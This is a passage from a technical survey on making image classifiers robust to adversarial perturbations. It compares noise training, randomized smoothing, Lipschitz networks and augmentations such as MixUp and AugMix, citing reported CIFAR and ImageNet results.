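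Pan has since proposed a different safeguard, which uses the running average of the weights because that average stays robust during a collapse. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-back images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average and continues training. Pan added this check to a single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With the check, all four runs were still robust at the end. They averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, almost the same as averaged PGD-AT, and took 1.05 hours instead of about 2. The method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, both slightly above averaged PGD-AT, but the check was never triggered on those two datasets.

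The outcome is sensitive to the timing of the reset. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one CIFAR-10 run reset an epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan also had to tune the strength of the penalties separately for each dataset. He notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The check could not detect one failure, because the run's accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-back images stayed high while its robustness on the test images disappeared.

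## Training on random noise

Training on random noise avoids the extra forward and backward pass that even the fastest single-step methods run for every training update. The training program adds a small random number to each colour value and then trains as usual, which takes almost no extra time. If the noise stays within the perturbation budget, an attacker could have sent any of the noisy images. But random changes mostly cancel each other out, unlike an attacker's, so even a model trained on a lot of noise may not withstand attacks.

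### Why noise is a weak substitute for an attack

In Goodfellow and colleagues' example of a linear unit, which adds up weighted inputs to give a score, the attacker's changes all push the score the same way. If a coin toss picks the direction for each colour value instead, the average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is much smaller than the attacker's shift:

$$\text{attack: } \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{random signs: } \epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \epsilon \|w\|_2$$

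If all n weights have the same size, the ratio between the two shifts is √n, or about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Random changes of 8 levels therefore move the score about as far as an attack of 0.14 levels. To match an 8-level attack, random signs would have to change every value by more than 440 levels, but the colour range has only 255. The chance that random signs produce even a tenth of the attacker's shift is about one in 66 million.

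The ratio is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest, and rises to about 96 when the noise is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. In either case the loss on a noisy image hardly differs from the loss on the original, so training on noisy images does little to make the model less sensitive to an attack.

### How many noisy copies a guarantee needs

More noisy copies might make up for the weakness of each one. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, worked out how many it would take. They measured robustness by the margin, which is the shortest ℓ2 distance from any training image to the decision boundary. Their main results assume two classes that a flat boundary can separate. They add copies of the training images, each moved a distance r in a random direction, and consider every flat boundary that still puts all the images and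 copies on the correct side. Training could return any of these boundaries, so the augmentation only guarantees the smallest margin among them. With M copies in d dimensions, that margin is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

$$r \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

The number of copies appears only inside a logarithm, so adding more increases the guaranteed margin very slowly. With 200 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (ten million in all) and δ at 5%, the guaranteed margin is at most 11% of the length of the noise. Guaranteeing a margin half the length of the noise would take more than 10¹⁶⁰ copies.

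Longer noise works better. If its length r is many times the desired margin, a number of copies per image proportional to d² is enough to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible margin. That is still a lot of copies, since d² is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10. The noise also can't be arbitrarily long, because copies of different classes start to overlap once r reaches roughly √d times the best margin.

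Augmentation needs far fewer points when they are chosen rather than random. Rajput and colleagues prove that d + 1 extra points, where d is the input dimension, can guarantee the best possible margin if the best boundary is already known when the points are placed. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,073 points. The best boundary isn't known for a deep network, but adversarial training at least uses the current model's gradients to choose its points. Rajput and colleagues call adversarial training a form of adaptive augmentation and leave its analysis to later work.

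These results describe the worst boundary that fits the data, and real training may well find a better one. They also apply only to training images. Rajput and colleagues extend them to curved boundaries, but assume that the classifier gives the same label to every point between nearby training images of one class. A nearest-neighbour classifier satisfies this assumption for small enough neighbourhoods, but whether a deep network does has to be tested by experiment.

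### What errors in noise reveal about attacks

Noise does at least help to estimate how close the nearest adversarial perturbation is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and has a standard deviation σ for each colour value (on a scale where the colour range runs from 0 to 1). If a linear classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, the distance from the image to the nearest error is

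$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% corresponds to −2.33, so with σ at 0.1 the nearest error is an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. A model can therefore classify 99% of very noisy images correctly and still fail on a change too small to see.

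Ford and colleagues checked whether this holds for deep networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both moved the nearest error away from the image, but adversarial training moved it farther.

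To keep every error outside the usual ℓ2 budget of 128/255, a noise-trained model that follows the formula can misclassify only about one in four million noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Actual networks make far more errors. Ford and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. With σ at 0.25, accuracy on noisy test images was 62.2%. Adversarially trained networks also do much worse on test images than on training images.

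Ford and colleagues prove a link between noise and attacks that holds for any classifier, but it only limits the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error. The link can fail for clean images. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small perturbations but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in heavy Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a trick that works only on near black-and-white digits, where the network can remove small changes with a threshold.

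They also suggest using accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick test for gradient masking. They tested several published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had already broken, and none was more accurate in noise than an undefended network. A defence reported to be robust to attacks is therefore suspect if it does not improve accuracy in noise.

### Noise training and adversarial training compared

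*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares noise training with adversarial training, using 229 models trained across seven datasets and ten architectures. It measures accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the chance that a correct answer stays correct when the image changes at random. The second measure ought to favour noise training, which in this benchmark adds one random change to each image, drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ box.

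The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and AT-PR. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the perturbation surrounded by the largest region of errors, which is meant to help against random changes. The two columns for random changes count only images that the model classified correctly before the changes.

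| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Still correct, random changes up to 0.03 | Still correct, random changes up to 0.12 | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 s |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 s |
| PGD-AT | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 s |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 25 s |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 s |

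Noise training is ten times faster than PGD-AT and loses less than a point of clean accuracy, but it gives no protection against AutoAttack, as the linear calculation suggests for noise of about the same size as the attack. More surprisingly, PGD-AT also scores higher on random changes, especially larger ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes models robust to random changes, and propose as a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random changes alone.

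That conclusion depends on leaving out the images each model misclassifies even without noise. PGD-AT misclassifies about 16% of clean test images and noise training about 6%. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a model gets right both with and without the noise. By this measure, noise training scores 93.3% and PGD-AT 83.5% for changes up to 0.03. At 0.08 the scores are 85.6% and 82.1%, and PGD-AT scores higher only at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on Gaussian noise, which does better than the one trained on uniform noise. By the same measure, it matches PGD-AT even at 0.12, at about 80% each. Noise training, which takes less compute, is therefore the better choice in most of these tests for someone worried about sensor noise and not about attackers.

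Noise training also generalizes better to new images than PGD-AT does. Its robustness to random changes of up to 0.03 was 4.8 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 11.4 points lower for PGD-AT.

CVaR, a more complex form of noise training, draws several random changes per image and trains mainly on those with the highest loss. It kept 33.45% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 0% against another 20-step attack that uses differences between the raw class scores. The large gap between two gradient attacks suggests gradient masking, so the 33% probably isn't real robustness. CVaR took 61 seconds per epoch, twice as long as PGD-AT.

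### Randomized smoothing: a vote over noisy copies

Gaussian noise can give a real guarantee if the classifier also uses it at test time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start by training an ordinary network (the base classifier) on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new image, they make many copies with fresh noise, run them all through the network and return the most common answer. Suppose the base classifier gives the winning class to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up to a share p_B. No change with an ℓ2 length below

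$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can then alter the result of the vote. This is a certified radius. It holds against every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The proof works because a small change to the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the copies could have come from either the original or the altered image. In the two-class case, Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier would lose the most votes when an attacker shifts the cloud by a change δ. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its share of votes for the winning class falls from p_A to

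$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other base classifier loses fewer votes, so the guarantee covers deep networks of any design. When p_A equals 1 − μ, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is also the distance given by Ford and colleagues' formula. For a single network, the formula only estimates the distance to the nearest error, but for the vote it gives a proven minimum for that distance.

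Suppose σ is 0.5 and the winning class gets 99% of the votes, leaving at most 1% for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Dividing R by √n, where n is the number of colour values, converts it to an ℓ∞ guarantee, because a change of ε in every value has length ε√n. On CIFAR-10 that gives 1.16/55.4 = 0.021, or about 5.3 levels, which is less than the usual budget of 8. Covering 8 levels would take a radius of 1.74 and a winning share of about 99.975%. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only three quarters of one level.

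Training on noise gives no guarantee on its own, but the vote works badly without it, because heavily noisy images look so different from clean ones that a network trained only on clean images often misclassifies the noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for an older smoothing method with Laplace noise. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 (ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes), the method certified 60.4% of CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on noisy images, and 12.8% with one trained on clean images.

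The amount of noise determines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the listed radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy of the vote | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
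| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 43%. The adversarially trained models in RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking average 76% against AutoAttack at the same radius, with much higher clean accuracy. However, the AutoAttack figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit that no attack within the radius can reduce. Smoothing looks much weaker against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because covering that budget requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which is beyond the table's last column.

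### Cheap training, expensive predictions

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its share of the votes. They set this limit so that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all the copies agree, 100 votes support a lower limit of only 93%. A limit of 99% takes 688 unanimous votes, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000. The number of samples therefore caps the radius that the program can certify, which is why the entries in the table drop suddenly to zero.

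Certifying one image on one graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would therefore take over 1,500 hours, and *RRISE* (2026) gives the same figure. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. The program answered correctly for 65% of the images and declined to answer for 12%. An attacker can make it decline by finding a change just inside the certified radius that makes the vote too close.

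Training on noise takes less computation than adversarial training, but the extra forward passes that smoothing needs for each prediction soon cancel the saving. Over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the attack steps of PGD-AT add about 50 million pairs of forward and backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, that is as much work as 150 million forward passes. Certification with Cohen and colleagues' settings would take that many passes for about 1,500 images. Plain votes over 100 copies would reach the same total after about 1.5 million predictions, while an adversarially trained model needs only one forward pass per prediction. Smoothing therefore saves computation overall for a model that makes few predictions, but not for a busy service.

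Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* cuts the forward passes per image from 2,000 to 51 in its setting, with 50 for the vote and one for the certificate. This weakens the guarantee, which limits the rate of wrong certificates on average over many images rather than for each image. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates the predictions to get radii that hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image. It reports certification almost ten times faster and a certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best older method in its comparison. Those figures depend on how well the linear approximation matches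 the network.

*Position* (2025), a critique of how much certificates contribute to security, still ranks bounds of Cohen and colleagues' type as the best performing for smoothing. The main alternatives to these bounds are Lipschitz networks, which need no noise. A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit K on how much its score can change per unit of change in the image. In a two-class task with the boundary at a score of zero, an image with score f(x) is safe within a radius of |f(x)|/K. Computing this radius takes one forward pass, and the guarantee is not subject to sampling error.

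One such network, BRONet, appears in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). It has 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 57.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 network with σ at 0.25 certified 42% at a slightly larger radius of 0.5 (127.5/255), but had lower clean accuracy and needed 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson have since scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion weights in *LipNeXt* (2026). They report state-of-the-art clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and on ImageNet a gain of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.

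Certified results at the usual ℓ∞ budget are much lower. In the BRONet paper's comparison, the best methods certify 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using training that bounds the range of values each unit can take. Their clean accuracy is 49% to 52%. PGD-AT with weight averaging reached 82% clean accuracy and 50% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but this robustness is not certified.

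## Ordinary image augmentations, alone and combined

Random noise protects poorly against attacks, largely because it has no structure. Ordinary augmentations make structured changes that flip, recolour, cover or mix training images but leave the content recognisable. A model that can handle these changes might rely less on the faint patterns that attackers exploit. Several papers since 2017 have reported that the newer augmentations make models more robust, but those results depend heavily on the attack, the perturbation budget and the rest of the training.

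### What the augmentations do

Classical augmentation means random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. The best-known newer methods either mix two images or alter one image more drastically.

| Augmentation | What it does to the image | Label | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | Averages two images, value by value, with random weights | Averages the two labels with the same weights | The model's scores should change steadily from one image to another |
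| CutMix | Pastes a rectangle from one image into another | Mixes the labels in proportion to area | The model has to recognise an object from a part of it |
| Cutout | Blanks out a random square | Keeps it | The model has to cope with missing parts |
| AugMix | Blends several randomly altered copies of an image with the original | Keeps it | The model should give steady answers under blur, noise or bad weather |
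| AutoAugment | Applies operations such as rotations and colour shifts, with settings found by an automated search | Keeps it | The settings suit the dataset |
| RandAugment | Applies a few operations drawn at random, all at one strength | Keeps it | It gives similar benefits without the expensive search |

MixUp comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, who define it as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

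Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. If λ is 0.7, the network might be trained on an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck, with a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". Training a PreActResNet-18 on such mixtures lowered its error on ordinary test images from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

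*mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* argues that training on blended images makes a network behave almost linearly between training images, with fewer sudden swings in its predictions. At points between CIFAR-10 training images, the gradient with respect to the image was smaller after MixUp training than after ordinary training. A smaller gradient should weaken an attack, because a small change to the image raises the loss by less. *Mixup Inference* (2019) adds that MixUp needs much less computation than adversarial training and keeps clean accuracy high.

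### MixUp as a bound on the adversarial loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* that the MixUp loss is approximately an upper bound on an adversarial loss, so training that lowers the MixUp loss should also limit the adversarial loss.

In their proof, they first rewrite MixUp to keep one of the two labels, chosen by a weighted coin toss, instead of averaging them. This leaves the average loss unchanged. Each image then moves part of the way towards another randomly chosen training image but keeps its own label. If λ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average move in this version is a third of the way.

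Suppose the colour values are centred so that the average training image is zero. The moves then shrink each image towards zero on average. For a linear classifier with weights θ that gets an image x right, shrinking the image lowers the score of the correct class by E[1−λ]·|θ·x|, where E[1−λ] is the average move. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of η can lower that score by η‖θ‖₂. The two drops are equal when

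$$\eta = \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\,\|x\|_2\,|\cos(\theta, x)|$$

MixUp therefore penalises the classifier about as much as an attack of that length would. The full proof also covers the second-order terms and extends the result to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero.

The protected budget is small because the cosine is close to zero when the weights and the image are nearly at right angles, as they tend to be when there are thousands of input values. A single budget for the whole training set has to use the smallest cosine of any image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a small network on 100 artificial inputs of ten values each, and the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training. If a CIFAR-10 network reached the same cosine, and the centred colour values had a typical size of a quarter of the colour range, the theorem would cover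 an ℓ∞ budget of 0.061 × 0.25 / 3, or about 1.3 levels. This is a generous guess, and it is still well below the usual budget of 8 levels.

The theorem also assumes that there are two classes and that the network has no bias terms (constants added inside each unit) and classifies every training image correctly. It approximates both losses with a second-order expansion, which is accurate only for small moves. The approximation was close in the paper's tests on a simple two-dimensional dataset. The paper claims only that MixUp helps against small attacks, which tend to be single-step. It demonstrates this with FGSM on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and leaves PGD to future work.

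A low MixUp loss doesn't guarantee good performance, even on unaltered images. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which a model can come close to the lowest possible MixUp loss and still misclassify original training data. Real image sets seldom cause this problem.

### Separating the new augmentations from the classical ones

Papers that reported more robust models from MixUp or CutMix usually flipped or cropped the images as well, so the benefit might have come from the flips or crops. They also tended to use a single augmentation probability, the share of training images altered. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) varied both the combination of augmentations and the probability.

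They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five augmentations: MixUp, CutMix, Cutout, Manifold MixUp (which mixes values inside the network instead of the images) and, on CIFAR-10 only, images generated by a diffusion model. They used each one alone and with classical augmentation (random rotations, colour changes and horizontal flips). They tried ten probabilities from 0.1 to 1, averaged three runs for each setting and attacked the networks with PGD. The table gives their summary of the changes relative to a network trained without augmentation.

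| Augmentation | Robust accuracy, used alone | Robust accuracy, with classical | Clean accuracy, used alone | Clean accuracy, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Large gain | – | Large gain | – |
| MixUp | Large loss | Small gain | Small loss | Large gain |
| Manifold MixUp | Large loss | Small gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| CutMix | Large loss | Small gain | Large gain | Large gain |
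| Cutout | Small loss | Large gain | Small gain | Large gain |
| Generated images | No change | Small gain | Large loss | Small gain |

In the results table from Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, classical augmentation gave a large gain in robustness by itself. The gain was small when MixUp, Manifold MixUp or CutMix was added, so these methods seem to have cancelled part of the benefit of the flips and rotations. Only Cutout left the large gain intact. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer augmentations improve robustness only in combination with classical ones, but these results are less favourable to the newer methods than that conclusion suggests.

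Robustness also depended on the augmentation probability, the share of training images altered. When MixUp or CutMix was the only augmentation, raising this probability made the networks less robust. The effect was weaker when classical augmentation was also used, and Cutout gave nearly the same results at every probability. A paper that tests a mixing method at only one probability can therefore overstate or understate its effect on robustness.

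These results come from attacks with very small perturbation budgets, 1/255 in ℓ∞ (an eighth of the usual 8/255) and 0.1 in ℓ2 (a fifth of the usual 0.5). Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose budgets just large enough to show differences between the models. Even at these budgets, the best CIFAR-10 networks misclassified roughly half of the attacked images. Classical augmentation seems to slightly increase the size of the smallest perturbation that fools a network, but a gain at 1/255 is little evidence of a gain at 8/255.

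### Rough decision boundaries and fragile features

To find out why the augmentations differ, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured how often a network changes its answer close to a test image. They call this decision-function roughness:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(y_{ij})\big]$$

For each of s test images, the program draws n random points y at distance ε from the image and counts how many the network puts in a different class. It samples only the surface of the ball of radius ε, because in high dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the surface.

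Networks with rougher decision functions were easier to attack, on both datasets and under both norms. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' finding that a network's errors under random noise indicate how close the nearest adversarial perturbation is. MixUp made the functions rougher as the probability of applying it increased, while with classical augmentation the roughness barely changed.

However, roughness is a poor estimate of the risk from an attacker. It is an average over random points in the ball, although Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues present it as an approximation of the chance that at least one point in the ball changes the answer. On CIFAR-10, roughly 0.3% to 1% of the random points changed the answer, while PGD succeeded on about half to nearly all of the images. Roughness is therefore useful only for ranking networks.

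Spuriousness, the second measure, is a measure of the training images instead of the network. It uses two altered versions of CIFAR-10 published by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. One emphasises features that an adversarially trained network relies on, and the other emphasises features that help an ordinary network but mean nothing to people. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues took 10,000 images from each version and 10,000 augmented training images, ran them through a third network and compressed its outputs to 100 numbers per image. They then checked which set contained each augmented image's nearest neighbour.

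MixUp and CutMix images had the most neighbours in the fragile set, and classically augmented images had the fewest. Adding classical augmentation to the other methods moved their images away from the fragile set. None of the augmentations produced images very close to the robust set, which makes sense because none of them uses adversarial perturbations.

Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that blending images may spread fragile features, while geometric changes move an object's parts around and encourage the network to learn sturdier ones. The spuriousness results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they compare only a few methods and the distances depend on which features the third network detects.

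### Single augmentations against ordinary attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested single augmentations on a WideResNet-34-10, a larger network than the ResNet-18. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for FGSM, ten-step PGD and C&W. C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a small change to the image that causes a wrong answer. Among the augmentations, RandomErasing is similar to Cutout, and Gmix and Hmix are hybrids of MixUp and CutMix. PuzzleMix is designed to keep the important parts of both images, and DiffuseMix uses a diffusion model.

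| Added augmentation | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | C&W accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.13% | 4.60% | 0.43% | 1.77% |
| RandomErasing | 92.07% | 5.59% | 0.80% | 2.23% |
| PuzzleMix | 90.99% | 4.92% | 1.31% | 2.04% |
| AutoAugment | 92.10% | 6.11% | 2.42% | 2.82% |
| RandAugment | 92.60% | 6.37% | 3.72% | 3.46% |
| DiffuseMix | 83.54% | 4.63% | 3.77% | 3.04% |
| AugMix | 92.02% | 3.75% | 4.75% | 3.69% |
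| CutMix | 90.55% | 23.43% | 4.89% | 12.19% |
| MixUp | 90.85% | 21.43% | 6.22% | 11.38% |
| Gmix | 90.99% | 31.74% | 12.79% | 11.73% |
| Hmix | 89.57% | 25.05% | 13.73% | 12.12% |

Accuracy under PGD ranges from 0.43% with no added augmentation to 13.73% with Hmix, so even the best method fails on about six in seven attacked images. Most of these methods barely change clean accuracy. The mixing methods look much better if judged by FGSM alone. Gmix keeps 31.74% accuracy under FGSM but loses more than half of that under PGD.

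The four mixing methods at the bottom of the table probably also had the advantage of additional soft labels, which the other methods lacked. Their figures are the same as, or close to, those that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere for training with such labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mixing images protects better than erasing or recolouring them.

On SVHN, MixUp and CutMix did worse than no added augmentation. PGD accuracy was 9.78% without them, 5.35% with CutMix and 1.36% with MixUp, which agrees with Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' results for mixing. AugMix did best there with 17.19%. (Wang and colleagues cite Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues as having found that AugMix alone makes models less robust, but the earlier study didn't test AugMix.)

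The CIFAR-100 results are harder to use as evidence of robustness. All ten networks, including the one without added augmentation, were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of a faulty test. Hmix has the highest PGD accuracy, at 17.21%, but its accuracy under C&W is only 7.54%. Wang and colleagues report no AutoAttack results.

### Blur and fog are not attacks

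Augmentation works much better against common corruptions, such as blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, than against adversarial perturbations. Common corruptions can change an image far more, but they don't depend on the model, whereas an attacker searches for the particular change that fools one network on one image. A network can therefore learn to handle typical blur and still misclassify any photograph after a small adversarial change.

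Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose one theory for both kinds of robustness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Yoo and Yoon show that a small change to the image has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights when the network is close to linear. Low loss on all images near a training image then implies low loss for all weights near the trained ones.

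Next, they assume that the augmentation can produce every image within an ℓ2 distance γ of the original, and that the network has zero loss on all augmented images. They prove that the loss then stays flat for every change to the weights up to a length of

$$\frac{\sigma^x_{\min}}{\sigma^\theta_{\max}}\,\gamma$$

The first σ describes how strongly the output changes with the image in the least sensitive relevant direction, and the second how strongly it changes with the weights in the most sensitive one. Yoo and Yoon measured 0.20 and 52.56 on CIFAR-100, so the guaranteed flat region is about 1/263 as wide as γ. They then use a known result about flat minima to derive an upper limit on the error for shifted test images.

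The theory guarantees less against attackers than it seems to. A network with zero loss on every image within γ is robust within γ by definition, but real training uses only a few random images from that region, and Rajput and colleagues' results on noise show that a few random samples guarantee little. The bound on the error also includes a term for how much the test images differ from the training distribution. Adversarially perturbed images almost never occur naturally, so this term can be as large as 1 for them, and the bound then allows an error rate of 100%.

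Yoo and Yoon's experiments clearly show the difference between corruptions and attacks. They trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix, DeepAugment and StyleAug. PixMix blends images with fractals and similar patterns, DeepAugment distorts images by running them through an image-to-image network, and StyleAug changes their artistic style. The corrupted test set, CIFAR-10-C, contains 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table gives accuracies, which are converted from their error rates.

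| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | PGD accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | PGD accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.25% | 69.46% | 22.33% | 1.52% |
| AugMix | 95.60% | 84.76% | 29.32% | 0.43% |
| RandAugment | 95.77% | 80.35% | 23.70% | 0.14% |
| PixMix | 95.75% | 89.43% | 34.76% | 0.54% |
| DeepAugment | 80.92% | 68.08% | 8.93% | 0.00% |
| StyleAug | 90.59% | 69.50% | 8.87% | 0.03% |

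Training with PixMix adds 20 points of accuracy on corrupted images and more than 5 on clean ones, but under attack at the usual ℓ∞ budget, the network classifies only about one image in 200 correctly. All five augmentations give lower accuracy under this attack than training without any. The attack used only seven PGD steps, so a stronger one could only lower these figures.

The ℓ2 results look better, with gains of 12 points for PixMix and 7 for AugMix, but they probably overstate the networks' robustness at the budget of 0.5. The attack took 20 steps of 0.0125, so its gradient steps could cover at most 0.25, half of that budget.

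On ImageNet, DeepAugment also improved robustness to corruptions much more than robustness to attacks. It reduced the corruption error from 69.37% to 56.68%, but the error under an ℓ∞ attack with only two steps and a perturbation limit of 2/255 barely fell, from 99.70% to 99.62%. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, AugMix raised accuracy on distorted images from 44.01% to 67.14%, while accuracy under FGSM fell from 4.60% to 3.75%.

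AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix led to flatter minima on CIFAR-10 by all three of Yoo and Yoon's measures. In these experiments, flatness was therefore associated with robustness to corruptions, but not to ℓ∞ attacks. Yoo and Yoon also claim that an augmentation helps more if it produces more images close to the originals. But on CIFAR-100, models trained with PixMix were more robust to both corruptions and attacks than those trained with AugMix, even though only 0.12% of PixMix images lay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the originals, compared with 9.93% for AugMix.

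### Do augmentations help each other?

Yoo and Yoon use the same idea to predict which augmentations work well in pairs. On CIFAR, DeepAugment and StyleAug produce almost no images close to the original, while AugMix produces many. Adding AugMix to either should supply the missing images and give a large improvement, while combining DeepAugment with StyleAug should help little.

They report that the experiments confirm this, but they compare the AugMix pairs only with DeepAugment or StyleAug alone, not with AugMix alone. AugMix is much better than the other two, so any pair containing it looks good in this comparison. Someone who already uses AugMix would want to know whether a second augmentation helps, so the next table compares each pair's accuracy with that of its better member alone, in percentage points.

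| Pair | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 attack, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 attack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix + DeepAugment | +0.20 | −0.89 | +1.38 | −1.37 |
| AugMix + StyleAug | −3.78 | −6.49 | −10.39 | −3.56 |
| DeepAugment + StyleAug | +5.66 | +8.84 | +3.77 | +0.84 |

The prediction fails in this comparison. The pair of DeepAugment and StyleAug was predicted to gain little but gained the most in all four columns, although AugMix alone was still better than the two together. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix made hardly any difference, and adding StyleAug to AugMix made the results worse. Both AugMix pairs did improve on AugMix alone by 0.2 to 1.3 points on a second set of corruptions, where AugMix already had an error of 5% or less.

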